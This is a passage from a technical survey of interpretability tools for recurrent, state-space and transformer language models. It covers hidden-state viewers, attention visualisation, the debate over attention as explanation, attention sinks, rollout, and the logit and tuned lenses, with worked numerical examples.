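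In a small LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, prepositions such as "with" and "for" fell into one word cloud and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" into another. Two units responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell" with opposite signs. The model had apparently learned something about parts of speech without labels, as Elman's much smaller network had.

Ming and colleagues also compared three kinds of network. The plain recurrent network's hidden state changed much more at each word than the LSTM's cell state, and they suggest that the LSTM's "lazy" updates help it remember. This is plausible, but a cell state is designed to change more slowly than a hidden state. Plotting the LSTM's hidden state instead might have shown a smaller difference.

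Their third network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state. The range of its responses was closer to the LSTM's, and they suggest this may be why the two perform similarly. Their own results don't fit this well. The GRU's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 116.4, which is closer to the plain network's 119.9 than to the 93.5 of the LSTM of the same size.

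The display was more useful in a second study, of a GRU with 50 units that classified Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Strong negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the word clouds, although they occurred in the data. One of the researchers suspected the model handled the two classes unequally and found about three positive reviews for every negative one in the training set. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the model, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared. Counting the labels would have revealed the same imbalance, but the display gave the researchers a reason to check for it.

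Ming and colleagues then showed the two GRUs to four experts, who all guessed correctly which one performed better. Chance alone would produce this result one time in 16. One expert had at first mistaken the memory chips for layers of the network.

### A map of hidden states

Averages hide what happens in a particular text. In *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021) trace the hidden state as the model reads one text, drawing a path from point to point on a map of all the states the model produced. They make the map with t-SNE, which turns long vectors into points on a plane and tries to keep similar vectors close together.

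Each point's colour shows the model's expected prediction, which is the answer it would give if the text ended at that word. For a film review, pink means negative, blue positive and grey uncertain. The idea resembles the logit lens, but it tracks the prediction from word to word instead of from layer to layer. The expected prediction is a real output of the model, since a text could end at any word.

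Garcia and colleagues used the tool on an LSTM with 100 units that classified film reviews with 85% accuracy. The hidden states formed a band running smoothly from negative to positive. In one review, the path of states jumped to strongly positive at an actress's name, although nothing before it was favourable. Garcia and colleagues call this an undesired bias. They could have tested this easily by replacing the name and running the review again, but they do not report doing so. The model also misclassified a negative review as positive. That review ended with praise for a different film, and the path shows the prediction changing there.

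t-SNE distorts distances when it flattens the hidden-state vectors into a map, so a longer line doesn't always mean a larger change. Garcia and colleagues found a case where the longer line represented the smaller change. Their tool therefore includes a bar chart of the true distances between successive states.

### From a vector to a matrix

Attention needs more memory and computation as a text gets longer, whereas a recurrent model's memory stays the same size. This advantage has brought recurrence back into language models. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent designs that, unlike an LSTM, can process all the words of a training text in parallel. Recent hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

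Some of the newer designs still have a vector for a state. Version 4 of RWKV did, while version 5 has a matrix. So do Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent part of Qwen3.5. In an LSTM, a gate controls each number in the cell state separately. In a matrix-valued state, each token writes to many entries at once, and later tokens retrieve information by sending a query. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give the rule for Mamba-2, here in the notation of keys, values and queries:

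$$S_t=a_tS_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t^{\top}q_t$$

The forget gate $a_t$ shrinks the old matrix. The outer product of the token's key vector $k_t$ and value vector $v_t$ is a matrix containing every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. The query $q_t$ then reads from the result.

Suppose a text places Alice in the garden and then Bob in the kitchen. Alice's key is (1, 0) and the value for "garden" is (3, 1). Bob's key is (0.6, 0.8) and the value for "kitchen" is (0, 2). With a forget gate of 0.9 at the second fact, the state is

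$$S=0.9\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1.2\\0&1.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.7&2.1\\0&1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

A query for Alice, (1, 0), returns (2.7, 2.1), which is 0.9 times "garden" plus 0.6 times "kitchen". The result includes some of Bob's location because the two keys overlap. The second entry, 2.1, is the sum of 0.9 from "garden" and 1.2 from "kitchen". An LSTMVis line for this entry would be accurate but would show little about either person's location.

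If the text later moved Alice to the hall, the Mamba-2 rule would add "hall" to whatever remained of "garden". Gated DeltaNet would first remove some or all of what the state held under the same key, then add "hall".

The size of the state is another obstacle. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model that *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies, each recurrent head has a state of 16,384 numbers, and each layer has 16 such heads. LSTMVis accepts any sequence of vectors, so in principle it could load a flattened matrix, but it would then draw 262,144 lines for one layer, about 500 times as many as Strobelt and colleagues considered readable.

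A change of coordinates can make a hidden state easier to read. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines small Mamba models trained to recall pairs of symbols. Their raw state has no visible pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary gives a token-by-token grid in which the stored pairs stand out. For a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary, the grid would have 10 billion cells, so a viewer would have to select a few rows.

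### Transformer tools on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three kinds of transformer tool on Mamba and RWKV. The logit lens and its trained variant, the tuned lens, produced readable predictions from intermediate layers. The tuned lens's predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba, the earliest layers decoded to the input word because the model uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could recover the correct answer to a question even after the models were fine-tuned to give a false one.

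Most of these methods carried over because they read from the residual stream, which the newer models also have. Neither the methods nor features from the stream show what is in the recurrent memory. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared such features in Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m and classed only 0.02% of them as diverging. Within that group, Mamba tended to group unrelated formatting quirks together. Nagaraj attributes this to Mamba's limited memory, but the two models also differ in size.

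Paulo and colleagues modified the model's recurrent state directly, a method they call state steering. They ran RWKV on the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English", took the difference between the two resulting states, and added half of it to the state just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. The model told the story in French. On multiple-choice questions about behaviour, steering both the state and the residual stream worked only slightly better than steering just one of them.

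### An attention map for Mamba

*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) points out that state space models such as Mamba pass information along implicitly in the hidden state. Mamba has no attention weights for a tool to display, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) showed in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* how to calculate comparable weights after the fact.

Their method works because Mamba's state update is linear once the input has fixed the gates. At each step, the model multiplies the old state by $A_t$, adds $B_tx_t$ for the new input $x_t$, and multiplies the state by $C_t$ to get the output. Writing out all the steps gives the output at position $i$ as a weighted sum of the inputs so far, where the weight on input $j$ is

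$$\alpha_{i,j}=C_i\left(A_iA_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\right)B_j$$

Suppose the state is a single number and the input has three tokens, with $A_2=0.9$, $A_3=0.5$, $C_3=2$, and $B$ values of 1, 0.5 and 1. The third output weights the first input by 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the second by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the third by 2 × 1 = 2. This calculation would not work for an LSTM, because its update passes the old hidden state through nonlinear functions.

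The resulting map looks like an attention map, but without a softmax its weights don't add up to 1 and may be negative. Mamba also has a separate map for each channel and each number in the channel's state. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has about 100N times as many maps as a transformer layer, where N is the size of the state. For display, they average over channels, so positive and negative weights can cancel. The basic map also leaves out a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens and a gate that scales the result. One of their tools uses gradients to include the gate.

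They developed these displays mainly on image models, where the explanations scored about as well as those for transformers of similar size. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) describes an interactive viewer of the maps, also for image models. The viewer plots each map as a point, so users can see which layers behave alike, and shows the underlying patterns on the image.

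### Testing what a matrix memory contains

Young's WriteSAE tries to break a matrix memory down into recurring parts using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. These patterns are usually vectors, but in WriteSAE they are outer products, the same shape that Gated DeltaNet writes to memory for one token. Researchers can therefore replace a real write with a learned pattern and observe the effect.

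Young made this replacement at 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B and compared the model's final predictions with the original ones. In 92.4% of cases, the predictions stayed closer to the originals when the pattern replaced the write than when the write was deleted. Beating deletion is a fairly low bar, and the replacements still changed the predictions. Matching the shape also made little difference at the main test site, because an ordinary autoencoder followed by a step that extracts an outer product did equally well. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the patterns beat deletion only 48% of the time, which is about chance. Retraining the autoencoder from another random start reproduced fewer than 1% of the individual patterns, so a catalogue of them would change with each training run.

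In hybrid models, a viewer must also show the memory that holds the information being studied. Attention layers keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, while recurrent layers keep only their state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 on a text, then kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state. With the cache alone, the models retained 64–98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact items. With the recurrent state alone, that accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy on the language of the answer was 70–80% with the recurrent state alone and 1% with the cache alone. When the researchers paired the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, the answer's content came from the first text and its language from the second. This is consistent with the French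 story that Paulo and colleagues obtained by changing RWKV's state.

Two other studies support this division of labour. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that removing attention from Qwen3.5 harms retrieval more, while removing the recurrent layers harms general next-word prediction more. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested whether retrieval in hybrids depends on attention alone. According to Kale and colleagues, the study found that switching off the attention heads eliminated retrieval and that the recurrent layers did not compensate.

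Kale and colleagues point out that removing a component puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so they swapped memories instead. They told the model that a ball belonged to Alice and that Alice was in the garden, then asked where the ball was. They replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with one from another prompt, which put Alice in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. As a control, they installed a memory with the original locations. In Nemotron-H, the swapped memory multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7 compared with the control. Further tests showed that the layers looked up the location by the person's name, not by its place in the list of facts.

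Retrieval from recurrent memory is therefore possible, though in normal operation it was too weak to change the model's top prediction. The effect appeared in four of the seven hybrids tested. RecurrentGemma's negative result is unsurprising because its state is a vector with no keys to look up. But two models with Mamba-2 memories also showed no effect, even though a smaller model derived from one of them did. Displaying the memory or knowing its design would not have been enough to tell these models apart.

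## Viewing attention in transformers

An attention display is a picture of the weights that one head computes on one text. In a heatmap, each row stands for the token that the head is updating and each column for a token that it takes from, so every row adds up to 1. For "Marie lost her", a full map might look like this, with the numbers from the earlier example in the last row:

| Updating | from Marie | from lost | from her |
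|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | 1.00 | – | – |
| lost | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| her | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The upper right is empty because no position can attend to a later one. The first row is 1 for every head and every text because the first token, here "Marie", can attend only to itself, so this row carries no information. Other early rows also look more concentrated than they are. Comparing each weight with an even split helps correct for this. A weight of 0.09 is low in a row of three, but it would be nine times the even share in a row of 100.

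A dark diagonal means each token attends mostly to itself, and a dark line just below the diagonal means each token attends to the previous one. A dark first column, which is very common, means nearly every token attends to the first one.

### BertViz

BertViz, which Vig presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), shows the text in two columns and draws attention weights as lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines represent larger weights. Vig demonstrated the tool on GPT-2 and on BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words.

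The head view shows one or more heads of a layer in different colours, and the user can click a token to see only its lines. BERT often processes two sentences at once, so the view can also show only the lines from one sentence to the other. Some heads linked each word to the one before it. Others linked items in a list, matching brackets, or a subject and its verb.

Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The model's continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" the doctor. In a head that seemed to link pronouns to people, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". Vig suggests that the tool could help locate the source of such a bias. This is a reasonable lead, but it comes from a single pair of prompts, and Vig did not switch off the head to see whether the continuations changed.

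The model view shows every head at once as a grid of thumbnails, one row per layer. BERT-Large has 384 heads, so this is a quick way to find the few that matter for a task. For example, someone studying how BERT recognises paraphrases could look for cross-hatched thumbnails, which indicate heads that connect the two sentences.

The neuron view shows how a head arrives at its weights. ("Neuron" here means a coordinate of the query or key vector, of which GPT-2's heads have 64.) After the user picks a token, the view multiplies its query by each key coordinate by coordinate, then shows the sums and the final weights. For the query of "her", (2, 1, 0, 0), it would show:

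| Position | Key | Query × key, by coordinate | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.67 |
| lost | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |
| her | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |

The first coordinate alone produces the whole pattern, which neither of the other views could reveal.

Vig used this view on a GPT-2 head whose attention fades gradually with distance. The queries were almost the same for every word except the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the text's content. A few coordinates, where the query-key product shrank with distance, seemed to account for most of the pattern. Vig proposes that changing these coordinates could lengthen or shorten the head's window but did not try it. The split into coordinates is exact but somewhat arbitrary, because rotating all of a head's queries and keys together would leave every attention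 weight in GPT-2 unchanged and could spread the same pattern over all 64 coordinates.

### exBERT: searching for similar contexts

Users can't tell from a line between two words what kind of relation the head has detected. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, address this with a search like the one in LSTMVis, which two of them had worked on. The user selects a token, and exBERT finds the 50 tokens in a reference text whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that token's vector. Bar charts summarise the matches by part of speech and grammatical role.

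In exBERT, the user can search by a token's hidden state or by the output of selected heads. To search by head output, exBERT scales each head's output to the same length, joins the outputs into one vector and sets the unselected heads to zero. A head's output is an average of value vectors weighted by attention, so this search reflects the values as well as the attention weights.

Hoover and colleagues masked the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and, at each layer of BERT, searched *The Wizard of Oz* for the words whose vectors were closest to that of the masked word. In an early layer, the closest matches were punctuation and words like "the". Verbs began to appear at layer 5 and dominated from layer 6. A search using the attention heads' output at layer 5 already returned mostly verbs, so the evidence for a verb apparently appeared in the heads'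 output slightly before it was visible in the hidden state.

In 18 of the head search's 50 matches, the heads attended most to the verb's direct object, as they did to "din" in the original sentence. No single head did this, but two together came close, so someone looking at one head at a time in BertViz would probably have missed this pattern. However, this example is one word in one sentence, and the search can only return matches from a single children's book.

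### AttentionViz: many texts in one plot

BertViz and exBERT show attention for one input at a time, so a user has to try many sentences to learn whether a pattern is typical. For each attention head, *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead plots the queries and keys from about 200 sentences as points in a shared space. Ideally, a query lies close to the keys with which it has high attention scores.

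Distance doesn't automatically match the attention score, which is a dot product. Two adjustments bring them closer without changing any attention weight. The first shifts all of a head's keys by the same vector $v$. For a query $q$ and keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$,

$$q\cdot(k_j+v)=q\cdot k_j+q\cdot v$$

The last term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. In the example above, adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to each key changes the sums from 4, 0 and 2 to 6, 2 and 4, but the weights stay at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. AttentionViz chooses $v$ so that the cloud of keys has the same centre as the cloud of queries. The second adjustment multiplies all queries by a number $c$ and divides all keys by it, which leaves the dot products unchanged.

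After these steps, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. AttentionViz then reduces the vectors to two or three dimensions with t-SNE or a similar method, which adds distortion. Neighbouring points may also come from different sentences, in which case the model never computed attention between them.

The resulting shapes indicate what a head does. In BERT, heads that formed spirals attended to the next token, and tokens were ordered by position along the spiral. In heads where each query lay on top of its own key, tokens mostly attended to themselves or to other copies of the same word.

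The plots also showed that many heads in GPT-2 have long keys and short queries, or the reverse. None of the experts whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed could explain this, but a later paper by another group linked uncontrolled growth in query and key lengths to unstable training. One expert distrusted the striking shapes because of the distortion: "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Another worried that so many heads and options would overwhelm people. The plots also leave out value vectors, which the team did not see how to add.

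### Long texts and thousands of heads

All these tools handle large inputs by showing only part of the data. A text of 2,000 tokens has about two million lines per head, so BertViz relies on the user to select tokens and heads. AttentionViz draws only the two largest weights for each token. This works for a focused head, but if a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, the two lines show only 4% of it and make those two tokens look more important than the rest. The sample sentences in AttentionViz are also short, about 25 tokens on average.

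The grid of thumbnails does not scale well to large models. AttentionViz could comfortably display 144 heads, but Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128, which would fill 112 such grids. Attention Flows, discussed in a later section, compares attention across layers and heads but handles only one sentence at a time.

### "Attention is not Explanation"

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether an attention heatmap shows which words caused a prediction. Their models combined a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer. Such a model computes a hidden state for each word, averages the states using the attention weights, and classifies the result. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, and detecting diabetes from hospital notes.

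Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with the gradient and with the change in output when the word is left out. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs. On the classification tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leaving words out. The two other measures generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

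Replacing the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately raised the agreement between attention weights and gradients to 0.65–0.81. This is probably because an LSTM's hidden state at one word also contains information from the words around it, so the weight on that state can't be read as the weight on the word itself.

Jain and Wallace also asked whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times per text, which often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but weights that emphasized "was" gave the same output. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. Positive diabetes cases were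 an exception, probably because those predictions depend on a few telltale words.

They acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth either, that many irrelevant words could lower τ, and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by the correlation results but not by the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number and was very likely to succeed.

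In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. First, they replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. Accuracy hardly fell on two news datasets, which they dropped because attention contributed too little there to be worth testing as an explanation. Second, they retrained the model from eight random starts to see how much the weights vary between training runs. The weights varied a lot on negative cases in the diabetes dataset, which makes the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.

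Third, they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. The training objective rewarded distance between the two sets of weights and penalised differences in output. Fourth, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. These are the F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1:

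| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | LSTM trained to attend differently | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

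The third column of scores supports Jain and Wallace, since a model can attend quite differently and predict equally well. The last two columns support Wiegreffe and Pinter. The learned weights help a network that has never seen the LSTM, while the adversarial ones mostly hurt it. (For the last column they used models with a stronger push away from the original weights. On diabetes, that push had already lowered the LSTM's own score to 0.690, so the IMDb result is the cleaner one.)

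The two sides mean different things by explanation. Jain and Wallace want a faithful one, in which the highlighted words are responsible for the output and highlighting different words would correspond to a different output. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides one explanation, not the only one, and that a plausible account is enough for some purposes. They concede that their results should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation cautious. Judging plausibility requires asking people, which neither paper did.

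Together, the experiments show that learned weights contain information about which words matter, but a heatmap is weak evidence that a particular word decided a particular prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments and reports later work in which the answer depended on the task. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone needs faithful attention when gradient-based measures already exist. This is a fair question for ranking input words, but someone studying the mechanism also needs to know which positions a given head takes information from, and gradients do not show that.

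None of the models in the 2019 dispute was a transformer. Attention maps are even harder to interpret in a transformer, because the weights leave out the size of the value vectors and each of the many attention layers mixes information between tokens again.

### Large weights on small vectors

Suppose a head reads a sentence that begins with a beginning-of-text token, and multiplying each value by the output matrix gives the vectors below:

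| Token | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector | Length | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beginning of text | 0.90 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 | 18% |
| not | 0.08 | (3, 4) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 | 78% |
| the | 0.02 | (1, 0) | (0.02, 0) | 0.02 | 4% |

A heatmap would show the head attending almost entirely to the first token, but most of what the head adds to the residual stream comes from the token "not".

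Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose displaying the length in the fifth column instead of the weight. They applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a sentence, yet changing those weights barely affected its predictions. The lengths explain why, because BERT's vectors for the separator are short and tend to be shortest where the weight is largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that attending to the separator is a way of collecting almost no information. BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them short vectors, but it does not tend to give them smaller attention weights.

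In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the weighted value vectors matched words with their translations more accurately than the attention weights did. Showing these lengths is a clear improvement for any viewer that can access the value vectors. But the lengths ignore direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out would both look important. They also don't show whether later layers use what the head adds.

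### Why many heads attend to the first token

In an earlier paper on BertViz, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig noticed that many GPT-2 heads put all their attention on the first token. He interpreted this as a null pattern that appears when the text doesn't contain the feature the head detects. Researchers now call the first token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the sink is more prominent in larger models. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8B version and 78% in the 405B version give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average.

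Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant. The first token is a convenient place to put that weight because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later position can draw information from it, while attention never changes the first token itself. For example, Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-text token, which has the shortest value vector, so the head does almost nothing by default.

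They argue that models need this to avoid over-mixing. If every head in every layer blended information from many tokens, all the vectors would gradually become alike. They tested the idea by changing one word in a prompt, for instance "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread through Gemma. It spread much further after they removed the beginning-of-text token. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts developed essentially no sink, and longer texts produced stronger ones. These results fit their account, but removing a token that a model has always seen could disturb the model in other ways. In one of their models, removing the token raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

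How a model builds its sink seems to vary. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, changed parts of the small GPT-2 model and measured the average weight on the first position from tokens in the second half of the text:

| Change | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Blank out the first token's own embedding | 56% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 2% |
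| Remove the constant that the model adds to every query | 25% |

In GPT-2, the sink therefore depends on the position, not on the token there. The first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into a few very large numbers, and the constant part of every query matches the resulting key. Other models lack one or another of these parts but still have sinks. In the models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed beginning-of-text token, the sink disappeared without that token.

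AttentionViz lets users hide the first token and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. This can reveal real patterns, but it can also magnify noise. In the example above, hiding the first token turns weights of 0.08 and 0.02 into 0.8 and 0.2. An almost idle head, with weights of 0.008 and 0.002, would produce the same display. Showing the first token's weight next to the map would let users tell the two cases apart.

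The sink token may sometimes hold information the model uses, in which case hiding the token would remove that information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work in which the sink token holds global information that affects the output.

Newer designs may reduce the problem. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a gate, added by Qiu and colleagues, that allows a head to output nothing. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The open model Kimi K3 includes such gates, and only 24 of its 93 layers use softmax attention. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters.

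The sink can appear outside the first column. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, it moves between steps, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink even in the attention maps that researchers calculate for Mamba.

### Following attention through several layers

By the second layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace it back to the input with a method they call attention rollout. They average the attention weights $W_\ell$ over the heads of each layer, mix in an equal part of the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

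$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Take a two-token text, "Marie" and "her". In layer 1, "her" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Marie", and in layer 2 only 0.1. After mixing in the identity, these become 0.4 and 0.05. The rollout from "her" to "Marie" is then

$$0.05\times 1+0.95\times 0.4=0.43$$

A map of layer 2 alone would suggest that "Marie" hardly matters, although "her" had already absorbed much of it in layer 1.

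Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each input token. They compared raw attention, rollout and flow with the effect of blanking out each word in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. At the last layer, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage of rollout and flow nearly disappeared on a BERT-type model that judges film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

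Their models could attend in both directions, and they warn that rollout favours early tokens in models that can't. In the example, "Marie" can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Ten more layers like the second would raise its share from 43% to 66%, even though "her" gives "Marie" only a tenth of its attention in each layer. *AtMan* (2023) presents a method that alters attention and measures the effect. In a test on a generative model, this method scored 73.7 for precision in finding the relevant part of a passage, while an adapted rollout scored 23.1. AtMan's developers ran that comparison themselves, and they also found attention flow too slow for large models.

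Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, so an attention sink still counts in full even when its value vector is near zero. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) accept the criticism, begun by Jain and Wallace, that attention weights should not generally count as faithful or causal explanations. They use rollout only to describe how attention passes information between inputs. In small transformers that estimate a person's age from blood chemistry, the rows of the rollout map grew more alike with depth. When the rows are nearly identical, the map no longer shows how the information received by one position differs from that received by another. Multiplying attention matrices can produce this similarity by itself, so it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. The rollout ranking of the inputs agreed with a gradient-based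 ranking on some of the top variables but only weakly overall.

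## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

Attention maps show which positions a transformer draws on, but not what it has computed by a given layer. The logit lens gives a rough indication of this by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the residual stream at some earlier layer, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and reads off the most likely tokens:

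$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose a model has three layers, a stream of only two numbers, and a vocabulary of "keys", "way" and "the". The unembedding vectors of these words are (2, 0), (1.5, 1) and (0, 2), and the normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square. At the end of "Marie lost her", the stream after the first layer is (1, 7). The mean of the squares is 25, so the normalisation divides by 5 and gives (0.2, 1.4). The logit for "way" is then 0.2 × 1.5 + 1.4 × 1 = 1.7. Doing the same for each word and layer gives these probabilities:

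| After layer | Stream | Normalised | keys | way | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | (1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (14, 2) | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Only the last row is the model's actual output. The other two rows show what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. Most viewing tools repeat this at every position and show the top token for each layer in a grid.

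The logit lens is plausible because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The final stream is the current one plus all later updates, and the lens sets those updates to zero. In GPT-2, the predictions read from successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction.

However, an early layer need not use the same coordinates as the output step. Suppose the stream after layer 1 were (2, 14) and the later layers only swapped the two numbers. The stream would already contain all the information needed to predict "keys", but the lens would show "the" at 70%.

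*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports failures of the logit lens in several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

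The lens is also biased: averaged over many texts, it gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence between the lens's average output and the final layer's was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the divergence between the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits. If a token's probability rises from layer to layer, the lens's bias may therefore be shrinking, rather than the model's prediction changing.

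### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for the change of coordinates with a translator, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that they train separately for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

In the swapped example, the ideal matrix would swap the two numbers back:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\14\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}14\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

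The lens would then show "keys" at 59%, the same as the final output.

Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts the translator to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\big\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

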